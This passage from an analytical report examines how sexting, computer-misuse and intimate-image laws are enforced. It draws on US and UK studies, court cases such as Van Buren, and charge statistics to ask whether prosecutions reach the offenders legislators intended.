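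Justice Gordon McCloud, who dissented with two colleagues, called such results absurd. She added that under the majority's reading, prosecutors could charge a twelve-year-old girl whom an adult had groomed into sending pictures of herself. Her main legal argument was that a law passed to protect a group does not criminalize its members' part in their own exploitation unless the legislature says so. She relied on *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), in which the US Supreme Court held that a woman could not be guilty of conspiring in her own transport across state lines for immoral purposes, although the federal statute also applied to "any person".

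The majority replied that *Gebardi* and the cases that follow it mostly concern accomplices and conspirators, while Gray had acted alone. Gordon McCloud answered persuasively that the Supreme Court had ruled out the conspiracy charge because, as even the government accepted, the woman could not be guilty of the main offence either. The majority's argument from the rest of the Washington code was better. Elsewhere in the same chapter, legislators had expressly excluded minors who receive payment for sexual conduct, so they knew how to write an exception when they wanted one. They had also declared that they aimed to stamp out child pornography at every level of distribution.

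Gray also claimed a constitutional right to photograph his own body. He cited a 2002 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that only appeared to show minors, because producing them harmed no child. The Washington judges answered that his picture showed a real minor and so had no protection. They declined to decide whether the state could charge two teenagers who willingly exchanged pictures, since Gray had not done that.

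### How often police arrested minors

Cases like these led some people to believe that American prosecutors were routinely turning teenagers into registered sex offenders. The best evidence comes from *How often are teens arrested for sexting?* (Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell, 2012). The researchers sent questionnaires to a national sample of 2,712 law-enforcement agencies, then interviewed investigators by telephone about 675 cases from 2008 and 2009. All the cases involved pictures of minors, made by minors, that investigators thought could count as child pornography. The researchers estimated that American police handled 3,477 such cases in the two years (95% confidence interval: 3,282 to 3,672).

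They sorted the cases using a typology from *Sexting* (Wolak and Finkelhor, 2011), which was based on about 550 cases. "Aggravated" cases involved criminal or abusive conduct beyond making, sending or keeping a picture. Some involved an adult, most often one who had seduced a younger teenager and asked for pictures. Others involved only minors, but one of them had meant to harm another, for example by blackmail or by humiliating a former girlfriend, or had taken or passed on a picture without permission. "Experimental" cases had none of these elements. Typically, a couple exchanged pictures, or a teenager sent one hoping to attract somebody.

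The table combines the published percentages with the national estimate. The estimated numbers are the product of the two, rounded.

| Type of case | Share of cases | Estimated cases, 2008–09 | Cases with an arrest | Estimated cases with an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult involved | 36% | 1,250 | 62% | 780 |
| Only minors, aggravated | 31% | 1,080 | 36% | 390 |
| Only minors, experimental | 33% | 1,150 | 18% | 210 |

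Over two years, police therefore made arrests in about 600 cases that involved no adult, or 300 a year nationwide. Wolak and Finkelhor cite a Pew survey in which 4% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had sent a nude or nearly nude picture of themselves. There were about 25 million people of that age, so roughly a million had sent one, or about 1,700 for every arrest case. The comparison is rough because many of those pictures would not legally have been child pornography, but prosecution would still be rare even if the estimate were far off.

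Sex-offender registration was rarer still, and Wolak and colleagues found it in only a few unusual cases. According to the medical news site MDedge, ten young people in the sample had to register after aggravated cases that involved no adult, about 5% of the offenders in such cases.

Reason magazine's *Sexting by Minors Is Much Less Common Than You Think* disputed a newspaper's reassuring account of these results. The figures partly support both readings. Any given teenager was unlikely to be arrested, but police still made arrests in almost one in five cases where investigators had reported no abuse, malice or adult involvement. Those 210 or so cases are the clearest examples of a law being used against the people it was meant to protect.

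Arrest is also an incomplete measure of harsh treatment. Police can refer a minor to juvenile court without an arrest, and an arrest may lead to no further action. Some of the cases counted as involving an adult involved an eighteen-year-old at the same high school as the younger teenager. The survey relies on investigators' accounts of their own decisions and covers only incidents reported to them. It is now more than fifteen years old, and most of the pictures then (63%) were sent only between phones and never reached the internet.

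### Who reports a picture, and what happens next

In terms of the selection model, the chance that police hear about a teenager's picture is tiny, but once they do, they can nearly always identify the sender. The decisive step is therefore the report, which often comes from a parent, a teacher or an angry friend with motives of their own.

Wolak and Finkelhor describe two cases that parents brought to the authorities. In one, parents called the police after finding that their sixteen-year-old son had received a sexual video from his seventeen-year-old boyfriend. The parents were upset that their son was gay. The older boy received probation and had to write an essay about what he had done. In the other, a mother found pictures of a fourteen-year-old boy on her twelve-year-old daughter's phone and demanded that the authorities prosecute him to the full extent of the law. When she learned that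 her daughter had also sent pictures, she wanted the girl prosecuted as well. Both children went to juvenile court and had to do 20 hours of community service.

Some more harmful incidents ended without charges. A boy of fourteen sent a topless picture of his thirteen-year-old former girlfriend to numerous other teenagers, who forwarded it until more than 200 students had it. Police seized over 150 phones, but they and the prosecutor charged nobody because so many young people had taken part and the police did not want to "mark kids for life". Wolak and Finkelhor chose these cases to illustrate their categories, so the cases cannot show how often such things happen. But they show that the seriousness of the harm does not reliably predict who ends up in court. Prosecuting 200 students is much harder than prosecuting a couple, and there is little basis for choosing which of them to charge.

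Prosecutors sometimes blocked charges that police wanted. In one case, a twelve-year-old girl told a 22-year-old man she was nineteen, sent him explicit pictures and pursued him aggressively. The police wanted to charge her, but the prosecutor refused. S.K.'s prosecutor could also have declined to bring charges but did not.

*'Young People Just Resolve It in Their Own Group'*, a study of how young people think adults should respond when someone spreads an intimate picture without consent, found that some avoid asking for help because they fear they have committed a crime themselves. Police and school campaigns that warn teenagers off sexting add to this fear, even in countries that do not prosecute consensual exchanges in practice. S.K.'s case would give any girl at her school a good reason to share this fear. A girl who sent a picture willingly may therefore say nothing when a boy passes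 it on, so he never becomes a suspect.

Girls may also account for an unusual share of young suspects in image cases. *Females' Engagement in Offline and Online Sexual Offending*, which compares suspects by sex and age, found that juvenile girls' sexual offences were concentrated in child-abuse images. The researchers said further work was needed to establish how much of this material the girls had made themselves, and whether willingly or under pressure. If they made most of it, most of the girls counted as suspects may be victims themselves.

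In England and Wales, outcome 21 keeps most children out of court but leaves a police record. In some circumstances, a chief officer may disclose that record to an employer checking an applicant for work with children.

### A thousand suspects in Denmark

The number of teenagers facing charges can rise quickly when reports come from a technology company instead of a parent. In January 2018 Danish police announced that they were charging about 1,000 young people with distributing child pornography. The young people had shared sexual recordings of two fifteen-year-olds through Facebook's Messenger service, some once or twice and others hundreds of times. Facebook had alerted the American authorities, who passed the material to the Danish police through Europol, the EU's police agency. Danish courts convicted many of the suspects and commonly gave them short suspended prison sentences. Even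 a light sentence could bar a young person from working with children for years.

The Danish case is a less clear example of misdirected enforcement than S.K.'s, because the suspects had spread a recording of other people, and the two fifteen-year-olds were the victims. The age of consent in Denmark is 15, so the sex may have been lawful, but circulating the recording was a serious wrong. The dispute is over whether a child-pornography offence is the right charge for a teenager who forwards a clip already going round the school.

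The American police who seized over 150 phones charged none of the students. The Danish police had a record of who had sent what, so they did not have to rely on confessions or search phones one by one. When police can identify senders that easily, only the wording of the offence and the prosecutor's restraint limit the number of defendants.

### Special sexting laws

Most American states have responded by changing their laws. Getty's 2019 survey found separate offences for minors, defences that only minors can use, and lighter penalties such as counselling, community service and classes on the risks of sexting. Connecticut made it a misdemeanour for a minor to possess or send such pictures. New York let some young people attend an education programme instead of facing a court case. Illinois treated the minor as in need of supervision. Getty counted 21 states without any such law, although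 his list names 23.

Washington amended its statute partly in response to Gray's case. Maryland's legislature was slower. After a lower court ruled against S.K., C.T. Wilson, a delegate from her county, introduced a bill in 2019 that would have decriminalised making or distributing such images for anyone under 18. Wilson admitted that it was too broad. It would have protected S.K., but also a boy who blackmailed a classmate for pictures. The committee held a hearing and took no further action. In the same session the legislature widened the child-pornography law again, to cover possessing computer-generated images indistinguishable from a real child under 16. Deepfakes were one reason for the change, so some teenagers who make sexual deepfakes of classmates may also be at risk of prosecution under it. This fits Stuntz's theory that legislators gain more from widening an offence than from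 narrowing it.

Colorado's 2017 law, among the more detailed, created several low-level offences for juveniles. A juvenile who keeps a sexual picture of another young person commits only a civil infraction if that person is at least fourteen, or less than four years younger than the juvenile, and the juvenile reasonably believes that they agreed to send it. The penalty is a fine of up to $50 or a programme about the risks of sexting.

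Supporters of such laws can point to T.B., whose pictures might have cost him $50 under the new rules instead of exposing him to sex-offender registration. A milder offence also gives prosecutors a proportionate charge for a teenager who cruelly forwards a picture, so they need not choose between a felony charge and no charge.

The objection to creating a lesser offence is net-widening, meaning that police may take formal action against minors they would otherwise have let go. In the 2008–09 survey, police made no arrest in 82% of experimental cases, perhaps in part because a child-pornography charge seemed absurd. An officer who would never arrest a fifteen-year-old for a felony may be willing to write a ticket. Suppose that, in the estimated 1,150 experimental cases, a new offence replaced all 210 arrests with tickets, and that police also issued tickets in half of the other 940. Each penalty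 would be lighter, but the number of cases with formal action would more than triple, from 210 to 680.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how damaging each kind of action is. In *Police‐initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior*, a systematic review of schemes that keep young people out of court, Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere (2018) note that minor delinquency is normal in adolescence. They warn that too harsh a response may make later offending more likely, while too lenient a response may fail to correct the behaviour. A couple who exchanged pictures willingly may have little to correct, so even a light penalty is hard to justify. The argument for a milder offence is much stronger when one teenager has hurt another.

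Both sides expect felony charges to fall under a new law, so counting those charges before and after it would not settle the dispute. A fair test would compare the number of minors who received a ticket, a warning or a compulsory class with the number whom police would previously have sent home. Few police forces kept records of the children they sent home, so net-widening is hard to measure. Any AI-misuse law that offers a lesser offence for young people will have the same problem unless police start recording informal outcomes before it takes effect.

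## Computer-misuse laws: insiders, low-skilled offenders and researchers

Computer-misuse laws forbid access "without authorisation", and an employer, website operator or government department usually decides who has authorisation and for what. An employee who breaks a workplace rule may therefore commit the same offence as a stranger who breaks into the network. Child-pornography statutes, by contrast, describe the forbidden images in some detail, so a teenager's lawyer can at least tell whether the law covers the teenager.

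### What "authorisation" means

The most widely used offence in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information. The Act defines the second phrase as using authorised access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Britain's basic offence applies to anyone who makes a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Neither offence requires proof that the accused defeated a security measure or did any damage. A hacker on another continent may commit either offence, and so may a bank clerk who uses her own password to open a neighbour's account.

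British courts took a few years to settle when employees who misuse their access to data break the Computer Misuse Act. In 1997 the High Court held that two police officers had not broken it by having a police computer operator look up cars for private reasons. Two years later the House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected much of that reasoning in the case of an American Express employee who had opened customer accounts not assigned to her and passed the details to an accomplice. The Lords asked whether she had authority to see those particular data, and found that she did not.

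American appeals courts disagreed for longer. In 2010 one upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had browsed personal records against his employer's rules. In 2012 another refused to treat breaches of workplace rules as hacking, partly because so many people commit them. Mayer's *Cybercrime Litigation*, a 2016 study of how the US law works in practice, cites surveys in which many, if not most, employees admitted to breaking their company's computer rules, which would be a federal offence on the broader reading of the law.

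Parliament and Congress both accepted that insiders might face charges, but they passed the laws because of outside hackers. Crawford (2021), in *The Computer Misuse Act and Hackers*, the thesis behind his article with Jensen, quotes the Law Commission, whose proposals led to the British Act, as saying that the basic offence was aimed at the remote hacker but would also cover "the employee or insider". Some MPs thought existing laws already dealt with insiders who stole or took revenge. Mayer found that the legislative history in Congress was mostly about hackers, with only a handful of references to employees misusing data, such as tax officials who browsed taxpayers' records.

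### Federal defendants in 2012

Mayer searched court documents and Justice Department announcements for federal criminal cases filed under the Act in 2012 and classified each by hand. He found 106 cases with 133 defendants. He was not a neutral observer, because he had taken part in two of the most disputed prosecutions under the Act, those of Aaron Swartz and Andrew Auernheimer, but he published his data for others to check.

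| Feature of the case | Defendants | Share of 133 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, consultant or contractor of the victim | 64 | 48% |
| No substantial relationship with the victim, or defendant unidentified | 44 | 33% |
| Bypassed no technical barrier | 65 | 49% |
| Bypassed a barrier only with someone's login details | 32 | 24% |
| Bypassed a barrier by other means | 36 | 27% |
| Involved a government computer system | 38 | 29% |

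Mayer also says that 57% of defendants faced charges arising from an employment or commercial dispute. But this figure counts everyone who was the victim's employee, colleague, customer, competitor or business partner, including, for example, a clerk who sold records to a fraudster but had no dispute with anyone. It is better evidence that victims usually knew the defendant, as the selection model predicts for cases that reach court.

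The most common type of defendant was a government employee who misused valid login details. Mayer counted 21 such defendants, 12 of whom worked in law enforcement. The 21 made up only 16% of all defendants.

Whether most defendants were hackers depends on whether using a stolen password counts as hacking. Mayer writes in the article's summary that most cases look nothing like the hacker archetype, but in his detailed assessment he writes that a little over half of the criminal charges arose from archetypal hacking. That count includes anyone who bypassed a technical barrier or disabled a system, about 78 people, so it covers someone who logged in to an ex-colleague's email with a guessed password. Without the password cases, roughly a third of defendants remain, some of whom were among the 17 who wrote or used malware.

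### Restraint, overlapping charges and prison

Mayer concluded that the criminal cases fitted neither side's description of the Act. Supporters of a broad law thought that prosecutors mostly used it against real hackers, while critics thought that they used it harshly against trivial misconduct. The critics' description was much more accurate for private lawsuits, which the Act also permits. Of 325 civil filings, 73% arose from business disputes and only 12% targeted strangers. In one case, a chain of surgical clinics sued a manager who had accused its doctors of covering up malpractice, on the ground that she had looked at the patient's electronic chart.

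Prosecutors were more careful than these private plaintiffs. They always specified which part of the Act the defendant was accused of breaking, and they charged 75% of defendants under only one part. Of the civil filings that also specified a part, 70% cited several. Prosecutors also mostly kept the Act's fraud offence for cases of financial fraud, while private plaintiffs used it in many kinds of complaints.

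But Mayer offers a less flattering explanation for the single charge. The Act's offence of taking information already carried up to five years in prison in many cases. The sentence for a second charge over the same conduct would usually have run at the same time, so the charge would have added work and little punishment. Prosecutors used a different charge more freely when it brought a heavier sentence. They charged 49 defendants with intentionally damaging a computer, which carries up to ten years, although Mayer thought most of those cases better fitted the offence of taking information.

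The same thing happened with offences outside the Act. Just over half of defendants (52%) faced at least one such charge, most often identity theft, which Congress had aimed mainly at forged documents and financial fraud. Of the 30 people charged with identity theft, 15 had got into somebody else's online account. The aggravated form adds a mandatory two years to any other sentence. Prosecutors were therefore selective in stacking charges, and often chose the one that carried the most prison time.

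The number of federal prosecutions grew quickly from the late 1990s to the early 2000s, then stayed nearly constant for about a decade, although cybercrime kept growing. Mayer took this as a sign that prosecutors had reached capacity. About a quarter of charges did not lead to a conviction, apparently mostly because the defendants were unidentified or beyond the reach of American courts.

Most people convicted under the Act did not go to prison. The share who did roughly doubled between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, to two in five, and then stayed there. The average prison term roughly tripled over the following decade. Prison terms under a year were normal in the 1990s and rare by the 2010s. Mayer takes the many non-prison sentences as evidence that most of the misconduct was minor. That is plausible, but first-time offenders with jobs and families tend to receive lenient sentences even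 for conduct that does real harm.

### Convicted hackers in Britain

Britain prosecutes few people for computer misuse. Crawford counts 384 people prosecuted under the Computer Misuse Act from 2008 to 2018, and 303 convictions. The Register's *Guilty of hacking in the UK?* (2019) puts prosecutions at 422 over about the same period, possibly because the two sources count differently. Nearly 90% of the prosecutions in 2018 led to a conviction, and an offender had about a 16% chance of going to prison.

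The latest official count comes from an answer the Solicitor General gave Parliament in October 2025, reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025) page. Between April 2020 and March 2025, 992 offences under the Act reached a first court hearing, 197 of them in the final year. The yearly number ranged from 179 to 232 with no clear trend. One defendant may account for several of these offences. The Crown Prosecution Service could not tell the Solicitor General how the cases ended. When an MP asked in December 2025 how many cybercriminals the courts had convicted, a justice minister gave no totals and referred him to the published statistics.

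The official Crime Survey estimated 883,000 incidents of unauthorised access to personal information in England and Wales in the year to March 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT. In the same twelve months, 199 offences under the Act reached court, or about one for every 4,400 incidents. Much of the gap arises because victims tell the authorities about only one computer-misuse offence in 14. Many cases also drop out after they are reported. According to ITPro's *Less than 1% of computer hacking offences resulted in prosecution in 2019*, 17,600 reported cases of hacking led to 57 prosecutions that year.

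Crawford and Jensen examined 132 of the people British courts had convicted. In 32 of these cases the offender had not bypassed any security control, and most of these offenders worked in law enforcement and had misused police systems. Crawford and Jensen sorted the other 100 by skill.

| Level | People | Average age | Women | Knew the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly skilled | 8 | 23.4 | 0 | 0 |
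| Semi-skilled | 28 | 23.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Low-skilled | 46 | 30.5 | 1 | 17 |
| Unskilled | 18 | 35.4 | 2 | 11 |

Crawford and Jensen put the number with some developed skill at 35 of the 100 in their text and 36 in their table, a difference that does not affect the result. The highly skilled had written their own malware, run destructive networks of hijacked computers or played a leading part in well-known activist hacking groups. The low-skilled were mostly former IT workers who damaged a previous employer's systems and people who used freely available software without hiding their tracks. The unskilled included someone who had retweeted a link to a tool for overloading websites.

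Sexual motives or revenge lay behind 27 of the 100 cases, and low-skilled or unskilled offenders committed 26 of those. These offenders used a computer to pursue an aim they already had. The young, ego-driven hackers familiar from films were mainly in the skilled minority. Press reports linked 17 of the 100 to a mental-health or developmental condition, most often autism, and 14 of the 17 were skilled or semi-skilled. The figure may be too low, since reporters do not always learn of a diagnosis, or too high if defence lawyers and reporters mention the condition more readily when the defendant is a young hacker.

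Because journalists favour striking cases, the sample probably makes convicted hackers look more skilled than they are. If Crawford found every highly skilled person convicted in the period, they were 8 out of 303, or under 3%. The period's end date is also in some doubt, because the thesis gives 2020 and the article gives 2018.

Crawford accepts that skilled hackers leave little evidence and can attack from countries that will not extradite them. Many of the people in his sample made basic mistakes, such as logging in from a home internet address or boasting on Twitter. He notes that prosecutors often charge hackers with fraud instead, particularly when they hacked in order to steal money. Some of the missing professionals may therefore be in the fraud statistics.

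### Employees and police staff

Hutchings and Collier's *Inside out* gives the fullest comparison of insiders with other offenders. It draws on the Cambridge Computer Crime Database, which covers arrests and prosecutions in the UK since 2010. The database covers more than Computer Misuse Act offences. According to Hutchings's *Cambridge Computer Crime Database*, it includes fraud, money laundering and misconduct in public office if the case has a link to computer crime, but excludes online harassment and child-abuse images.

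After excluding acquittals and dropped charges, the researchers had 702 cases from 2010 to 2018. In 635 of these, they could tell whether the offence took place in the course of a job, and in 149 (23.5%) it did. These insiders were older than the other offenders, averaging 37 against 31, and 34% of them were women, compared with 14% of outsiders. Technical skill was needed for 13% of the insiders' offences and 56% of the others, and only three insider cases had any international element.

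Courts sent 40% of insiders and 68% of outsiders to prison, but the prison terms were similar in length for both groups. Looking up data can be a serious offence. One of the youngest insiders, a 21-year-old secretary at a county council, opened highly sensitive records about a victim of child sexual abuse and gave them to her boyfriend, who was one of the accused.

Police officers and staff accounted for 51 of the 149 insiders (34%). Another 74 worked for private organisations, including 19 for banks or other financial institutions, and the rest worked in health services and other public bodies. Hutchings and Collier cite a Swiss survey as evidence that employers differ in whom they report. Only 29.3% of commercial firms and 9.5% of financial firms in the survey reported employees' crimes to the police, and breaches of company secrecy were the least likely to be reported. A bank may dismiss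 an employee without going to the police because it worries about its customers' confidence, while a police force has a legal framework for investigating its own staff and can refer cases directly to a prosecutor.

The police share has since grown. Hutchings found that it was 47% of cases in the last six months of 2023 and 56% of concluded cases in the first half of 2024. Williamson (2025), in *Police 100 Times More Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted*, an analysis of the same database for the British news site Novara Media, found that police officers and staff made up 42% of everyone convicted in 2024. Her figure for January to June is 53%, compared with Hutchings's 56%, perhaps because they counted on different dates or defined a concluded case differently.

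The headline that police are a hundred times more likely to be convicted comes from dividing 42% by 0.4%, their share of the UK population. The figure compares people who have access to a police database at work with people who do not, and it doesn't measure how often either group breaks the law.

The police share could also have risen without any increase in the number of police cases. From 2010 to 2018, police made up about 8% of the cases that *Inside out* could classify. If the number of police cases had stayed the same, the share would have reached 42% only if all other cases had fallen by nearly nine-tenths. If the other cases had held steady, police cases would have had to increase about eightfold. Hutchings suggests that forces are catching more of their own staff, that misuse is common, and that prosecutions for other cybercrime have fallen away since the pandemic.

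Because the database relies on news stories and police announcements, heavier coverage may also explain part of the rise. Several scandals, including a serving London officer's murder of a young woman, made police misconduct a major news story in the early 2020s, so reporters may now cover minor cases of database misuse that they would have ignored in 2012.

### Race, sex, age and education

Neither British study records race or education. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) gives both for U.S. federal defendants, but for a group much wider than hackers. It covers 2,590 people sentenced between fiscal years 2014 and 2021 who had used hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, the part of the internet that requires special software. Only 525 of them (20%) had hacked, and the Commission's definition of hacking includes phishing (tricking people into giving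 up their passwords). The Commission does not publish separate demographic figures for those 525.

| Characteristic | Used one of the three technologies | All other federal offenders | Fraud, with the technologies | Fraud, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 68.6% | 21.5% | 52.0% | 41.9% |
| Black | 14.2% | 20.5% | 27.0% | 30.1% |
| Hispanic | 10.5% | 54.1% | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| Male | 94.0% | 86.8% | 92.4% | 66.9% |
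| US citizen | 87.3% | 58.0% | 71.4% | 83.4% |
| College degree | 22.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21.3% |

A third of the comparison group (33.1%) had committed immigration offences, compared with four of the 2,590 people in the technology group. Those cases lower the comparison group's share of citizens and college graduates and raise its share of Hispanic defendants. This partly explains why offenders who use technology appear whiter and far better educated than other federal offenders in the first two columns.

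The fraud columns are a fairer comparison because 78% of the hackers were in court for fraud or theft. Among fraud offenders, the education gap almost disappears and the racial gap shrinks, but the gender gap grows. The technology group was also slightly younger. Its median age rose from 30 in 2014 to 34 in 2021, while the median for other federal offenders stayed at 35. Over the same period, its white share fell from about 80% to about 60%, and its Black share rose from 4% to almost 20%.

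The Commission probably missed many insiders. Its staff found cases by searching sentencing documents for words such as "hacker", "malware", "botnet" and "phishing", and then read the files. The record of a police officer who used his own password to look up a former girlfriend might contain none of those words. The Commission's hackers and Mayer's defendants are therefore different groups, and the racial make-up of insiders is unknown.

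### Researchers and activists

The best-known defendants under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act resemble neither hackers nor insiders. Aaron Swartz, an internet activist, downloaded millions of academic articles through the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Federal prosecutors charged him with offences that carried a maximum of decades in prison, and he took his own life in January 2013, before his trial. Andrew Auernheimer helped expose a flaw in AT&T's registration system for iPad users. The system gave a customer's email address to anyone who sent it the matching identification number. A jury convicted him and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so it never settled whether he had broken the Act.

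Mayer found that prosecutors rarely charge security researchers, journalists or ordinary consumers, but the fear of a charge may still affect many people. A researcher who wants to test a company's website cannot know whether a prosecutor would treat the test as access without authorisation, and the maximum sentences are long enough to matter even if the risk is small. A group of security experts told Congress in 2013 that the Act discouraged valuable work.

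Civil suits under the Act added to the worry. Sony sued a young man who had examined its PlayStation 3 console, and Boston's transit authority obtained a court order to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its ticketing system. British researchers have made similar complaints and campaigned for a statutory research defence. Nobody has a good measure of how much research the laws have prevented, because the evidence consists mostly of researchers' statements and a few lawsuits, and researchers who abandon work for fear of prosecution are unlikely to publicise it.

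Some charges concerned conduct that few people would call hacking. In 2015, a Florida sheriff's department charged a middle-school pupil with a felony under the state's computer-crime law for logging in to a teacher's computer and changing the background picture. Federal prosecutors charged gamblers who had exploited a fault in slot machines, and dropped the case only after a judge recommended dismissal. They also charged Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, over a fake MySpace profile used to torment a 13-year-old girl who later killed herself, arguing that the profile broke the site's terms of use. A jury convicted Drew of minor offences, but the judge threw out the verdict in 2009 because a law that made every breach of a website's terms a crime would be too vague. As in the case of the Washington boy who harassed a woman by phone, prosecutors charged cruel conduct under a law written for something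 else.

### Van Buren and the charging policy of 2022

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in June 2021 in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia. He had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. His login was valid, and his department allowed him to use the database for police work, but a jury convicted him of exceeding his authorised access.

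The Court overturned that conviction by six votes to three. Justice Barrett's opinion held that people exceed authorised access when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as a closed file, folder or database. Someone allowed to open a file does not break the Act by opening it for a bad reason. Barrett added that the government's reading would have made a "breathtaking amount" of everyday computer use a crime, including personal email on a work laptop.

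Justice Thomas, who dissented, relied on ordinary ideas about property. He wrote that a valet may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. The comparison fits Van Buren's conduct rather well, but Thomas's approach would let employers define the scope of a federal crime through the conditions in their staff handbooks. The majority left open whether a written policy can make information off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password, so lower courts have had to work that out.

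By a rough estimate from Mayer's 2012 figures, the ruling would have helped at most the 65 defendants who bypassed no technical barrier, almost half of the total. The true number would be smaller, because some of them had probably left their jobs or opened records that were closed to them. The ruling most clearly helps people like the 21 government employees with valid logins, but even they could face other charges if they took bribes, disclosed medical records or searched motor-vehicle records for a forbidden purpose. States also have their own computer-crime laws, and the ruling does not determine how state courts interpret them.

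In May 2022 the Justice Department published a new charging policy for the Act, which directs federal prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Such research means testing or investigating a system solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such systems safer. The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner. It also rules out charges against people who merely embellish a dating profile, use a false name on a site that forbids it, or check sports scores at work. Prosecutors must consult the department's specialist computer-crime section before bringing a charge.

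The policy instructs prosecutors but gives defendants no rights in court, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors, such as those in Florida, or stop companies from suing. It also largely confirmed existing practice, since Justice Department officials had already told Congress in 2015 that they had no interest in prosecuting harmless breaches of terms of use. So few researchers faced charges before the policy that a fall in their number would be hard to detect. If the policy has had an effect, it is more likely that researchers now take on work they would once have avoided.

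The court statistics cannot yet show how the ruling affected insider cases. The Sentencing Commission's figures on hacking end in September 2021, less than four months after the decision. Before that, they varied between 55 and 81 people a year with no clear trend. The Commission's search terms would also have missed most of the relevant defendants. Repeating Mayer's count for cases filed after 2022 would be a better test. The share of defendants who bypassed no barrier should have fallen well below 49%, unless prosecutors now argue that the records were off limits.

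### Whether charging police insiders is misdirected

Prosecuting police officers who misuse databases is misdirected only in the sense that they do not resemble the hackers whom MPs described in 1990. The harm they do is sometimes worse than what teenage hackers do. Williamson gives the example of Mark Cranfield, an armed royal protection officer who used police systems to find a victim of intimate-image abuse and then harassed her in the hope of starting a relationship. Justin Fraser, a sergeant in Lancashire, checked a junior colleague's location 178 times. A woman who reports a crime has to give the police her address, and she cannot switch to a competitor as a bank's customer can.

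*Former Met PC guilty of sharing policing information with domestic abuse victim*, an announcement from the IOPC, which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, describes a London officer who gave a woman crime reports and details of victims in cases unrelated to hers. An IOPC director called such misuse a form of corruption. Other laws besides the Computer Misuse Act cover some of it. Misconduct in public office carries a heavy sentence but is difficult to prove, while the data-protection offence of obtaining personal data without consent brings only a fine. Penalties under the Computer Misuse Act fall between the two.

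The Act does not distinguish well between degrees of wrongdoing. An officer who stalks victims and a clerk who once looks up a cousin out of curiosity may commit the same basic offence, so prosecutors and judges have to distinguish them through charges and sentencing. Harrogate News reports a North Yorkshire case in which a man named Barker searched police records for people he knew personally and got a criminal record for it. Dismissal might have been enough in some cases of that kind, but police staff know the rules, and the public has little reason to trust a force that deals with every case in private.

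The stronger complaint about the British figures is that they count only cases that reach court, and Hutchings suspects that a great deal of similar misuse in private companies and other public bodies never does. She also fears that bad publicity will tempt police chiefs to stop prosecuting their own staff. If they did, police would make up a smaller share of defendants and hackers a larger one, but victims of remote attacks would be no better off.

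## Intimate-image laws: former partners and cases that end without a charge

Prosecutors mostly use intimate-image laws against the offender legislators described, a man who shares sexual pictures of a former partner, but they charge very few such men. In England and Wales, about 19 in 20 intimate-image offences that police record do not lead to a charge, although police have identified a suspect in most of these cases.

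### Charges in 25 police forces

Jones obtained case outcomes from 25 police forces in England and Wales for July 2021 to February 2026. The forces recorded 21,905 intimate-image offences and charged or summonsed somebody for 1,047 (4.8%) of them.

| How the case ended | Offences | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or summons | 1,047 | 4.8% |
| Police had a suspect, but the victim did not support action | 6,848 | 31.3% |
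| Police had a suspect and the victim's support, but too little evidence | 5,417 | 24.7% |
| Everything else | 8,593 | 39.2% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others, and probably consists mainly of offences that had no identified suspect or were still under investigation. The two rows above it total 12,265 offences, or 56% of the total, in which police had a suspect but nobody was charged.

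Charge rates varied widely between forces. Dyfed-Powys, in rural Wales, had the lowest at 0.9%, but that was one charge for 112 offences, and a second would have doubled the rate. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between larger forces. Cheshire brought charges for 94 of 907 offences (10.4%, the highest rate), and Devon and Cornwall for 41 of 1,384 (3.0%). All 25 forces apply the same law. If they had all matched Cheshire's rate, they would have brought charges for about 2,270 offences, more than twice the actual number. But Cheshire may have had stronger cases or recorded fewer weak ones.

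Jones works for Refuge, which supports victims and campaigned for the 2021 offence of threatening to share intimate pictures, so the charity has an interest in showing that police enforce the law badly. The study lists each force's figures, which anybody can check. A bigger weakness is that its main analysis leaves out 18 forces, including London's. The omissions have probably not made the police look worse than they are, since Davis (2025), in *'Revenge porn' betrayal of thousands of women*, reported Home Office figures of 40,110 offences over five years, of which only 3.2% ended in a charge.

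Charge rates for similar offences are also low. According to the Home Office, police had secured a charge in 4.7% of the sexual offences and 4.5% of the stalking and harassment offences that they recorded in the year to March 2026, against 7.3% for all offences with a direct victim. These early figures can rise a good deal. For sexual offences recorded in the year to March 2025, the charge rate was 4.2% at first and 7.4% a year later. The 4.8% for intimate-image offences includes many cases that are several years old, so police probably charge intimate-image offences somewhat less often than sexual offences in general.

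### Victims who withdraw and evidence that police lack

The 56% combines two problems with different remedies. In the larger group, the victim declined to support a prosecution or stopped supporting one.

Some victims fear what a former partner will do if the case goes ahead. Others do not want several officers looking at the pictures, or have had to tell their story repeatedly. Jones reports that officers told some women they should not have shared the pictures in the first place. These accounts come from women who sought Refuge's help and may have had worse experiences than most. The attitude also exists outside England. Eaton and McGlynn (2020), in *The Psychology of Nonconsensual Porn*, cite interviews with 70 Canadian police officers, who often did not regard the sharing of intimate pictures as sexual violence.

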